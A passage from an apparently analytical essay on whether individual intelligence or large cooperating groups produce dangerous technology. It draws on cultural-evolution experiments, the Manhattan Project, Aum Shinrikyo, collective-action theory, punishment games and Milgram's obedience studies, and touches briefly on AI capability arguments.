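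Experiments that vary only group size have produced conflicting results. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student first watched a video showing how to make a good tool, then played 15 rounds and saw his teammates' designs and scores after each. Only the groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools that matched or beat the ones in the video. In *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

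Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2021) released data for *Sociality influences cultural complexity* from two experiments in which participants could learn from either one or five members of the previous group. In one, beginners used image-editing software, and over ten successive groups their skill improved steadily when each had five teachers but not when each had one. The other started with people trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher.

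Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with 543 students making paper planes. Over eight generations, planes flew 1.21 metres further when each student saw one earlier plane, but didn't fly significantly further when each saw two or four. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too many to keep in mind. Participants in the earlier experiments could look up the best scorer and ignore everyone else, whereas the plane-makers had to study every plane they were shown. If this explains the different results, extra people help a group only when its members can tell whose work is worth copying.

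*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) is more relevant to weapons, because it tested whether a group could make something that its members could not have made alone. Derex and Boyd gave 300 students 45 minutes to build a totem pole in a computer game, starting with six raw materials. Players could combine up to four items at a time, which gave 209 possible first attempts, nearly all useless. Successful combinations produced new items, such as axes, which players could combine in turn. Even a basic log required at least eight discoveries.

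In a game where players tried to build a totem, 87 per cent of people in groups of six who could see each other's methods succeeded, compared with 18 per cent of people playing alone. The average score was 1,461 in these groups and 181 alone. In the groups of six, 70 per cent of players did at least as well as the best of the 60 people who played alone, but nobody in a group of three beat that person.

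This comparison somewhat overstates the groups' advantage, since six people playing for 45 minutes do six times as much work as one, and nobody played alone for four and a half hours. Still, knowing the methods clearly helped. When groups of six could see what others had made but not how, the average score fell to 654, and again nobody beat the best lone player. A group that captures a finished weapon without the instructions for making it is in much the same position.

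### Whether numbers alone explain technology

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's model and most of the evidence for it. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and if people learn only from their parents (p = 0 in the equation), population size has no effect. They also think the Tasmanian example is wrong. Bone points, which are easy to make, are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they went on making seaworthy canoes and woven baskets. By 2016, eight studies had compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running short of food, and only two found that population size mattered.

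Henrich and colleagues reply that p only has to be above zero. If learners mostly copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same, and there is good evidence that young hunters learn first from their parents and later from better hunters. They also say that the failed tests used the wrong number and should have counted everyone who shares information. A small group that trades with its neighbours is part of a much larger population by that count. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because few researchers can measure that number for past societies.

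Part of the disagreement may come from studying different kinds of society. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that population predicted the number of tools among small farming and herding groups, regardless of their risk of food shortage. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that several surveys of hunter-gatherers found risk to be a better predictor than population. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), a study of ancient northern South America, keeps the idea of a minimum population but adds that conditions must also be stable before several new technologies are likely to appear together.

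The argument about weapons holds even if Henrich's equation is wrong. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialists may account for the results that support the equation, since larger societies have more specialists and each can spend years on one craft. Division of labour would then explain what Henrich attributes to having more people to copy. Either way, the complicated technology comes from a society and not from an unusually gifted person.

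### The Manhattan Project

The American programme that built the first atomic bombs had about 129,000 workers at its peak in June 1944, and roughly half a million people worked on it at some point. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford. Much of the uranium ore came from a mine in the Belgian Congo. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnet coils at one of the Oak Ridge plants.

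Many of the operators at that plant were young women just out of high school, who watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what the machines did. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge, noticed that they were producing more than the physicists who had developed the machines. He proposed a race to the physicists' leader, Ernest Lawrence, and the women won. Nichols thought they won because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations, while the women just corrected them. The project therefore had high shared alignment, although most of its members did not know what they were working towards.

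Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project went to making the bomb materials at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the project's official history, puts Oak Ridge's share of the cost at about 63 per cent and Hanford's at 21. Los Alamos, where many of the famous physicists worked, took about 4 per cent. If a perfect mind had done all the work of Los Alamos instantly and for free, the project would still have cost about 96 per cent as much. The uranium bomb's design was ready months before there was enough enriched uranium to fill it.

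Grace uses the same project to argue that we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than a society can. A hundred thousand people worked on the project for several years, so that expectation is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". The project still needed a vast amount of labour even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, joined it. Grace allows that it might have taken twice as much labour without certain people, but thinks these were more likely the people running it than the scientists.

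Those percentages probably understate what a better mind could have done, because it might have found a cheaper method instead of just working faster. American engineers gave up on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges during the war. Others later made the centrifuges work, using a small fraction of the electricity that the main wartime method needed. But this took years of building and breaking prototypes, and enriching uranium still required a factory.

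Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb spread much faster than the factories needed to make its fuel. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California began an experiment in which three physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons tried to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory thought would probably work. Only about twenty years earlier, designing a bomb had been a job for the world's best physicists. The three beginners still lacked the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build one.

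### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had far more money and expertise than most terrorist groups. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its assets at close to a billion dollars. Its members included a chemist and a virologist with graduate training, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill huge numbers of people. On 20 March 1995 five members released the nerve agent sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway. They injured thousands of people and killed 13, far fewer than the 192 killed by the lone arsonist at Daegu.

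Aum's attempts to use biological weapons failed. The group released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it had a strain that vets use as a vaccine, and nobody is known to have died. Its chemical weapons programme was more successful, and a sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people. Aum also built a plant to make sarin by the ton, but the plant leaked, broke down and never worked as planned.

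Detection also limited the damage. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the group hurriedly destroyed its stock. When the group learned in March that the police were about to raid it, members made a new batch within days. The new sarin was impure, and they released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas. The raid came two days after the attack.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, attributes the problems in the group's weapons programmes to its structure as well as its haste. Asahara's authority as leader made it easy to start and fund these programmes, but it also distorted them. Secrecy kept the number of people involved small, and Asahara gave important jobs to trusted followers who were not always the best qualified. Much of the skill needed is practical and comes from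 people who have done the work before. A secret group can't easily hire such people or ask them for help.

This is good evidence that money and a few trained scientists are not enough. But Aum failed partly because of bad luck and bad management, so another group of that size might succeed. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are not.

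### Whether a few people might be enough

The *minimum coalition* for a plan is the smallest number of willing participants it needs to succeed. For the first atomic bomb, this number was very large because the work needed a large staff to keep coming to work. Once a weapon exists, the minimum coalition for using it can be far smaller, because the miners and engineers who helped make it don't have to approve of how someone uses it.

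In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this possibility to its extreme. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at governing itself globally. In his best-known example, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Some people would want to use this method, and nobody could undo the discovery.

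If only one adult in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be several thousand of them worldwide. Today most can do little, because they would need helpers, and looking for helpers exposes them. If one person could make such a weapon alone, they could all act at once.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that no such technology exists. History gives some support to both sides. The Livermore experiment showed that bomb design became far easier within twenty years, and microbes reproduce without a factory. But eighty years after Hiroshima, only states have built nuclear weapons, and Aum's attempts to use germs as weapons failed. The hypothesis challenges the claim that the greatest harms need many willing participants. It is compatible with the collective brain, because the collective brain would put such a weapon in a few people's hands.

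### Whether intelligence came first

Defenders of individual intelligence object that it took unusual brains to make language and shared knowledge possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took roughly this side in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more weight on knowledge that accumulates across a society.

The totem experiment gives Yudkowsky's side some support, because it suggests that copying achieves little when nobody has good ideas to copy. Derex and Boyd also had simple computer programs play the game by choosing combinations at random. Groups of six programs that could copy each other's discoveries scored 99 on average, about half as much as one person alone. Intelligence made a bigger difference in groups, where people scored 15 times as much as the programs, than in solo play, where they scored less than four times as much.

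But good ideas depend on inherited knowledge too. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) gave a similar game to 1,243 people. Some saw pictures of real things, such as stones and branches, and others saw the same items as abstract symbols. People who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others, because they couldn't use what they already knew, for example that sharp stones cut.

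Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that much of human intelligence comes from language. Few people, if any, could invent words for exact numbers, but children learn them easily and can then think about quantities they would otherwise struggle with. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with some kinds of reasoning that don't involve words.

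It seems most plausible that influence runs in both directions. Chimpanzees raised by people don't learn to talk, so something in the individual brain must matter a great deal. All humans have it, though, and differences in intelligence among them matter much less than what earlier generations left them and whom they can work with. Grace's argument holds if an advanced AI system compares to us as a gifted person compares to an average one. If the gap is more like the one between us and chimpanzees, we can infer little about what the system could do from the history of human geniuses.

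### Why a proof needs no factory

Mathematics is the exception that Grace allows, because a mind slightly better than the best human could surpass all of society there. Such a mind would still draw on the collective brain. An AI system learns from what earlier people wrote, including their mathematics, and runs on chips that a great many people designed and made. But it needs no new workforce for each problem. (Whether many AI agents working together do better than one is a separate matter.)

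A proof is made of symbols, so it is finished once someone has written it down correctly. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language called Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A failed attempt wastes only some computing time, so a system can make enormous numbers of attempts and keep the one that works.

A correct weapon design, by contrast, is only a document. Someone still has to obtain the materials, build the machines that process them and find out why the first ones break. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay about AI, makes a similar point with the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human play within days because it could play against itself without limit, and the game it practised was exactly the game it had to win. Physical work doesn't allow that kind of practice. Simulations help, but they leave out details that nobody knew were important. The essay concludes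 that hardly any individual could become much more intelligent than the surrounding culture. That may be too strong for mathematics, where a program can also practise and check its work on a computer, but the point about trial and error applies to anything that has to work in the physical world.

A better mind can therefore design a weapon much faster, but still has to wait for a factory to make it, and the factory needs people until robots can replace them. Malicious software is the main exception, because its author can test it on a computer and copy it at almost no cost. But to kill anyone with it, an attacker has to work through machines that other people built and connected, such as a power grid or hospital equipment.

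## How a group gets its members to act together

A group that wants to build a weapon or fight a war needs many of its members to take part. The Manhattan Project, for example, would have produced nothing if most of its workers had stayed at home. But some members would rather leave difficult or dangerous work to others. Even when all are willing, they may hold back because each doubts that the others will act. Groups use pay, punishment and public ceremonies to overcome these problems, and large groups nearly always put some people in command of others.

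### The free-rider problem

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people in large groups usually won't act on a common interest, though economists had long assumed they would. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. If he cares only about his own income, he keeps his money. This is called the *free-rider problem*. Each member does better by leaving the effort and expense to others, so the group may not pursue a goal that all its members want. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, credits Hobbes and the Scottish philosopher David Hume with the first full statements of the argument, and notes that only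 Hume saw that the size of the group matters.

Written as a formula, a self-interested member joins only if

pB + S > C

where p is the chance that this one contribution decides the outcome, B is what the member gains if the group succeeds, and C is the cost of contributing. S is anything the member gets only by joining, such as pay or an avoided punishment.

Suppose that 10,000 people share a goal worth 1,000 to each of them, that contributing costs 10, and that each contribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. The expected benefit of contributing, pB, is then only 0.1, so S has to be more than 9.9 before anyone joins. Without S nobody contributes, even though together they would gain 10 million for a total outlay of 100,000 if they all did.

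Making people want the goal more helps little. If success were worth ten times as much to each of them, pB would still be only 1. A payment of 10 for joining, or a fine of 10 for staying away, would be enough to get them to join.

Members of a small group may not need such a push. If p is 1 in 50, pB is 20, which is twice the cost. Olson adds that a member with far more at stake than the rest may act alone, and the others benefit without contributing. He sees this in military alliances, where the largest members tend to contribute more than their share.

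Olson finds that large groups that last nearly always have what he calls selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they did their part. Many trade unions have made membership a condition of employment and picketed workplaces during strikes. Some American farm organisations collect most of their dues by deducting them from rebates that farmers get from cooperatives. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no job that could depend on membership, and they have not organised on a large scale anywhere. Social pressure can serve the same purpose as money, though mostly in small groups or in large groups made up of small ones, such as armies.

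### Punishment in the laboratory

The formula assumes that people are selfish, and economists have tested this with public-goods games, in which players choose between keeping money and putting it into a shared fund. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into the fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, whether or not they had given anything, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. If everyone gave everything, each player finished the round with 32 tokens. If one player kept everything while the others gave everything, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24.

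In earlier games of this kind, people started out less selfish than the formula assumes. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which players gave 40 to 60 per cent of their money in the first rounds, but by the last round 73 per cent of them gave nothing.

Fehr and Gächter's students also played ten rounds in which they could punish each other. After seeing what everyone had given, each player could assign every other player up to ten points, and each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token and ten points cost 30. The option changed behaviour greatly, although in theory it should have made no difference, because punishing a stranger costs money and brings nothing back, so a purely selfish player would never do it. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 20, that players put into the project.

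| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players mostly punished those who had given less than the others, and punished them more the less they had given. In the fixed groups, people who had held something back and been punished gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time. Anger seems to explain much of why players punished. When Fehr and Gächter asked other students how they would feel about meeting someone who gave 2 while the rest gave about 16, the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. Players punished each other even in extra sessions where nobody met the same person twice.

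In the first round, groups that could punish their members earned about 40 per cent less than groups that couldn't. But once players believed the threat, groups seldom had to punish anyone, and by the last round those with fixed membership earned about 20 per cent more than groups without punishment.

A much larger experiment suggests that punishment often leaves a group worse off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, varying fourteen features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first and broader wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered the groups' earnings by about 11 per cent on average, once the costs of punishing were included. The effect on earnings ranged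 from a 44 per cent loss to a 43 per cent gain, depending on the version. Whether players could talk to each other was the best single predictor of this effect.

How dangerous a group is depends more on what its members contribute than on what they earn. A warlord wants fighters to turn up, and may not care if the threats that bring them leave them all worse off. Punishment raised contributions fairly consistently, so it worked better by this measure than the dispute over whether it benefits players would suggest.

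### When members punish the wrong people

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that some groups also punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher. Boston students rarely did this, and they gave an average of 18 out of 20 tokens when punishment was available. Students in Athens did it often, and they gave 5.7 tokens, compared with 6.4 when nobody could punish. In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

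Revenge is the most likely explanation. Players didn't know who had punished them, but someone who had given little could guess that it was a generous player and retaliate. Punishment of generous players was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students can't represent 16 countries, and the correlation could have other causes. But letting members punish each other clearly does not reliably make them cooperate. Herrmann and colleagues think this is one reason why modern states discourage revenge and reserve the power to punish for themselves.

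One problem with professional punishers is that they may punish for the money. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people in which one player chose whether to share $20 with another, and a third could take some of the first player's money. Cooperation suffered when the third player was offered a bonus for punishing. A punisher who profits from every fine has a reason to fine even people who shared, so sharing offers less protection.

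Punishing free riders takes effort and risk, so members can leave that to each other too. In a group of four, anger is enough to make people punish anyway, but a lone student who takes on a crowd of free riders, or a villager who takes on an armed gang, is likely to achieve little. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play a game in which the effect of punishment depended on how many members joined in. The players could send each other messages, and in one version each group left written advice, which was read aloud to the next group. Coordinated punishment developed over successive groups. It required players both to resent free riders and to expect that others would act on their resentment at the same time.

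### Why willing people wait for each other

Someone who won't punish alone may be glad to do it with others. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, distinguishes such coordination problems from free riding. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part, but only if enough others do. They will join once they expect that, without being paid or threatened. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. They might all march or all stay at home, and either way their expectations of each other would be correct.

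Sending each member of a group a message is not enough to get them to act together. In one of Chwe's examples, you and a colleague are at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to you both to get off for a drink. Each of you wants to go only if the other does. If you hear the shout but can't tell whether your colleague did, you stay on. If you see her look up, you know that she heard it, but she may not know that you did. In that case she'll stay on, so you should too. You both get off only if the shout is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end.

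People rarely need to think through an endless series of such steps, because some situations settle all of them at once. If the two colleagues catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, each sees that the other is looking back, and neither has reason to doubt any of the steps.

Chwe argues that public ceremonies get thousands of people to act together. Kings used to tour their countries in procession, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz attributed the effect of these tours to the symbols on display, which tied the ruler to what the society held sacred. Chwe thinks this leaves out the size of the crowds. Someone who watches the king pass sees all the other people watching and knows that the next town will see the same procession. If people obey a ruler partly because they expect others to, the crowd is as important as the symbols. A ceremony can backfire for the same reason. Crowds at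 public executions sometimes turned on the executioner and freed the prisoner, because the authorities had brought together people who objected.

People can be badly wrong about each other when they have no such occasions. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did. A ruler can benefit from this kind of ignorance. Egypt's government had kept the price of bread constant for decades, and when President Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and mixed cheaper corn flour into them. Chwe's explanation is that each buyer might notice the change but couldn't tell how many others had. The example illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, since many buyers may not have noticed the change.

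A study by Eric Arias in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village in southern Mexico, comes closer to a test. It measured how a radio drama against domestic violence affected villagers' attitudes. According to Chwe, the drama had no significant effect on people who heard it on a CD player at home, but it did have one on those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The programme was the same, so the difference must come from how people heard it. Common knowledge could explain it, or people may just have adjusted their answers to their neighbours' reactions. The study also measured attitudes, and people risk much less by changing an opinion than by joining a revolt.

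### How one person can decide whether a crowd acts

People differ in how many others must act before they will, and Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number a person's threshold. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts by throwing a stone. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

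If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still throws a stone, but everybody else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot has only one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. The two crowds are almost equally willing to riot, and it would be hard to distinguish them by surveying their opinions.

For everyone to join, each level of participation has to be enough to bring in somebody new. This means that for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The second crowd fails when L is 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. They are far more eager than either of Granovetter's crowds, but no one acts, because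 each of them is waiting for someone else to act first.

An organiser can exploit this by paying any one of the 99 onlookers in the crowd that got stuck to throw a stone. Two people would then be acting, both people with threshold 2 would join them, and the rest would follow. The organiser would gain 99 participants by paying only one, so in a case like this a small S for one person accomplishes as much as a large payment to everyone.

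Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes than the one in the example. Granovetter's paper did not test his model against data, and the model assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never deviate from them. When Macy and Evtushenko let people act slightly at random, joining a little early or late, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a few early joiners can bring in people who were waiting for a larger crowd. Random behaviour can even start a movement in a group that has too few people willing to go first, and both effects grow stronger in larger groups. But people in a large crowd see only those near them, so a riot may die out on one side of a square even when there are enough willing people on the other. The safest conclusion is that knowing what people want is not enough to predict whether they will act together, even if a single person seldom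 decides the outcome.

### Command and its costs

A commander removes much of this uncertainty. Soldiers who hear an order to advance don't have to estimate how many of their comrades feel brave, because they all know that the others heard it too and expect them to obey. A commander also has officers whose job is to notice who stayed behind, so punishment no longer depends on angry comrades who are willing to punish at a loss to themselves. As Olson points out, a conqueror who keeps order can collect taxes from everyone, so one person can gain enough to justify the great trouble of running such a system.

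Command depends on what a group's members expect of each other. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that if each man in a group believes that all the others will obey a person claiming to be their superior, then all of them will obey. They don't have to respect that person or share his goals. This is also why authority can collapse suddenly, and why a coup depends heavily on which side soldiers expect other soldiers to join.

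But a chain of command makes it hard for leaders to know what is going on. Suppose every superior directs ten people. To direct 10,000 workers or soldiers, a leader needs 1,110 supervisors in three layers, and deals in person with only ten of them. News from the bottom is reported four times before it reaches the leader. If people leave out one problem in ten each time, the leader hears of about two-thirds of the problems. Superiors who directed only five people each could watch them more closely, but the group would then need about 2,500 supervisors, who could otherwise work or fight, and reports would pass through more hands.

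Poor supervision also pushes leaders towards harsh punishment. In the earlier example, S had to be more than 9.9. If superiors catch only one shirker in twenty, the penalty for each one caught has to be more than 198 to have the same effect. This is one reason an army that can't watch its soldiers closely may shoot deserters, even though a fine would be enough if it caught all of them.

Harsh penalties give people a stronger reason to hide failures, which can leave leaders with worse information. During China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958, local officials who feared punishment for poor harvests reported enormous ones. The government took grain from the countryside based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

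Even a leader who received honest reports would still have subordinates who want different things. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has other interests and knows more about what is happening. A general wants a patrol to find the enemy, but the men on the patrol want to come back alive, and they can sit behind a hill until morning and report that they found nobody. The problem is much smaller where superiors can measure results, as Kenneth Nichols could at Oak Ridge.

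Leaders who can't measure results often choose subordinates they trust over more able ones, as Shoko Asahara did in Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes. Leaders can also give local commanders more freedom and judge them by what they achieve. This makes better use of the commanders' knowledge, but it also makes it easier for them to pursue their own ends and perhaps build a following. No arrangement gives a leader close control, good information and low administrative costs all at once.

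### Acting together without shared values

Fear can lead people to join an attack they don't believe in, and milder motives can lead them to join other group actions. In Chwe's example of a protest, militants will march with a handful of others, moderates wait until marching looks reasonable, and some people don't care about the cause but enjoy being in a crowd. Someone may even join an action he thinks is harmful because being left out would be worse.

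People can enforce cooperation without believing in it. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish, cites a one-round experiment in which free riders punished others as much as cooperators did.

Shared alignment is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change quickly while people's values stay the same. When Fehr and Gächter removed the option to punish from groups that had started with it, contributions dropped in the next round.

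Shared values still help. People who would be ashamed to stay at home supply part of S themselves, so they need less pay and fewer supervisors, and they may carry on when nobody is watching. A group that relies on fear can get the same effort only while its members believe someone will notice if they stop, so it uses much of its strength to watch them.

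## How ordinary members are brought to kill

Pay, threats and ceremonies can get people to work in a factory or join a march, but getting them to kill someone at close range is harder. People who have killed this way often describe shaking, vomiting or drinking heavily afterwards. Yet organised groups have got hundreds of thousands of ordinary people to join in killing prisoners, neighbours and children. Researchers mostly explain this by obedience to authority, splitting the task so that nobody has to face the whole result, loyalty to comrades, ideology, fear of punishment or material gain. There is evidence for all six, but none accounts for every killer.

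### How strongly people resist killing

The most famous evidence for such resistance is probably worthless. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote that only 15 to 25 per cent of infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a typical battle, which he attributed largely to an ingrained reluctance to kill. He said the figure came from group interviews with about 400 companies soon after they had fought. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks showed no sign of such a count. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war. Some officers complained that their men fired too much, and the officers did not describe the mass failure to fire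 that Marshall reported.

Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because soldiers also hold their fire when they are frightened or can't see a target. The behaviour of people who shot defenceless victims is better evidence. Nazi leaders introduced gas vans in 1941 partly because shooting women and children at close range put psychological strain on the men who did it.

Some writers think instead that humans have an innate tendency to kill each other. Dotto (2024) argues this in *Ambassadors of peace*, partly from chimpanzee raids. The raids don't settle the matter, since people could be quick to attack outsiders in some circumstances and still find it hard to kill a person who is pleading with them.

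### Milgram's obedience experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would go in hurting a stranger when a scientist told them to. Volunteers came to Yale University for what they believed was a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and moving up one switch each time to 450. The learner was an actor in the next room and received no shocks, but the volunteers heard him cry out and demand to leave. When they hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases in turn, from a polite request to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

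Psychiatrists who read Milgram's plan expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 did. Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results. The table shows some of these results.

| Version | Volunteers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
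| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Volunteer reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

When volunteers were free to choose the shock level, hardly anyone went to the maximum, so few of them can have wanted to hurt the learner. Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts, 43.6 per cent of 740 people obeyed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that small changes in a situation can reduce the share of people who obey from a large majority to a small minority, but poor evidence that most people will follow any order.

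The groups were small, though, and comparing one version with another can mislead. Milgram ran the same version twice at Yale with different actors, and 26 of 40 people obeyed in one run and 20 of 40 in the other. When he ran a matching version in a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed. Writers often cite the difference between 26 and 19 to show that Yale's prestige mattered, but the two Yale results differed by almost as much.

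It is also unclear how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked them later, only a little over half said they had been sure that the learner was in pain. *Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behaviour. But it argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure to produce high obedience, and that the conclusions drawn about human nature rest on a selective account of the results.

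Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the experiment in full. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to leave, because 79 per cent of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point had continued to the end. In the main version, about 70 per cent were ready to go on, slightly fewer than in the 1960s. If 79 per cent of those had continued, about 55 per cent of the whole group would have reached 450 volts. That final figure is a guess, and Burger had screened out people whom the experiment might distress, who may have been more likely to refuse. Seeing one other person refuse made no significant difference in this study, whereas seeing two people refuse did in Milgram's.

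Obedience up to 150 volts was even higher in Poland. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 volunteers who only examined the learner went that far, compared with 31 of 40 who had first taught the learner the material. That difference could be due to chance.

### Why Milgram's volunteers continued

Milgram came to believe that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. But his own data fit this badly. When he asked volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves.

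Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that the volunteers continued willingly because they identified with the experiment's purpose. (The two papers are by different Haslams.) Volunteers tended to go on when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice. Many seemed pleased afterwards to have helped science, and one wrote that he was "happy to have been of service". On this reading, a leader who wants people to do terrible things has to persuade them that the cause is good.

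Grzyb and Dolinski dispute nearly all of this evidence. The experimenter had promised volunteers that they could leave at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke that promise and may have made them angry. Only people who had already resisted three times were told this, which would also make refusals more common. People who have just hurt someone have an obvious reason to say it was for science. In another experiment, obedience was just as high when volunteers thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test.

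Haslam and Reicher's account also predicts that people will obey more in versions of the experiment that make them identify with the experimenter. *Shock Treatment* reports a strong correlation between identification and obedience, but it relies on observers' guesses about how Milgram's volunteers would have felt, because Milgram never measured identification. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that 11 of 46 volunteers interviewed after the original experiments said, without prompting, that they had continued because the experiment was important. This shows that some identified with its purpose, but about three-quarters did not mention its importance.

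Embarrassment may explain many of the others. In versions where volunteers could stop without openly defying the experimenter, about 11 per cent went to the end, compared with 55 per cent where stopping meant a confrontation.

### Splitting the task

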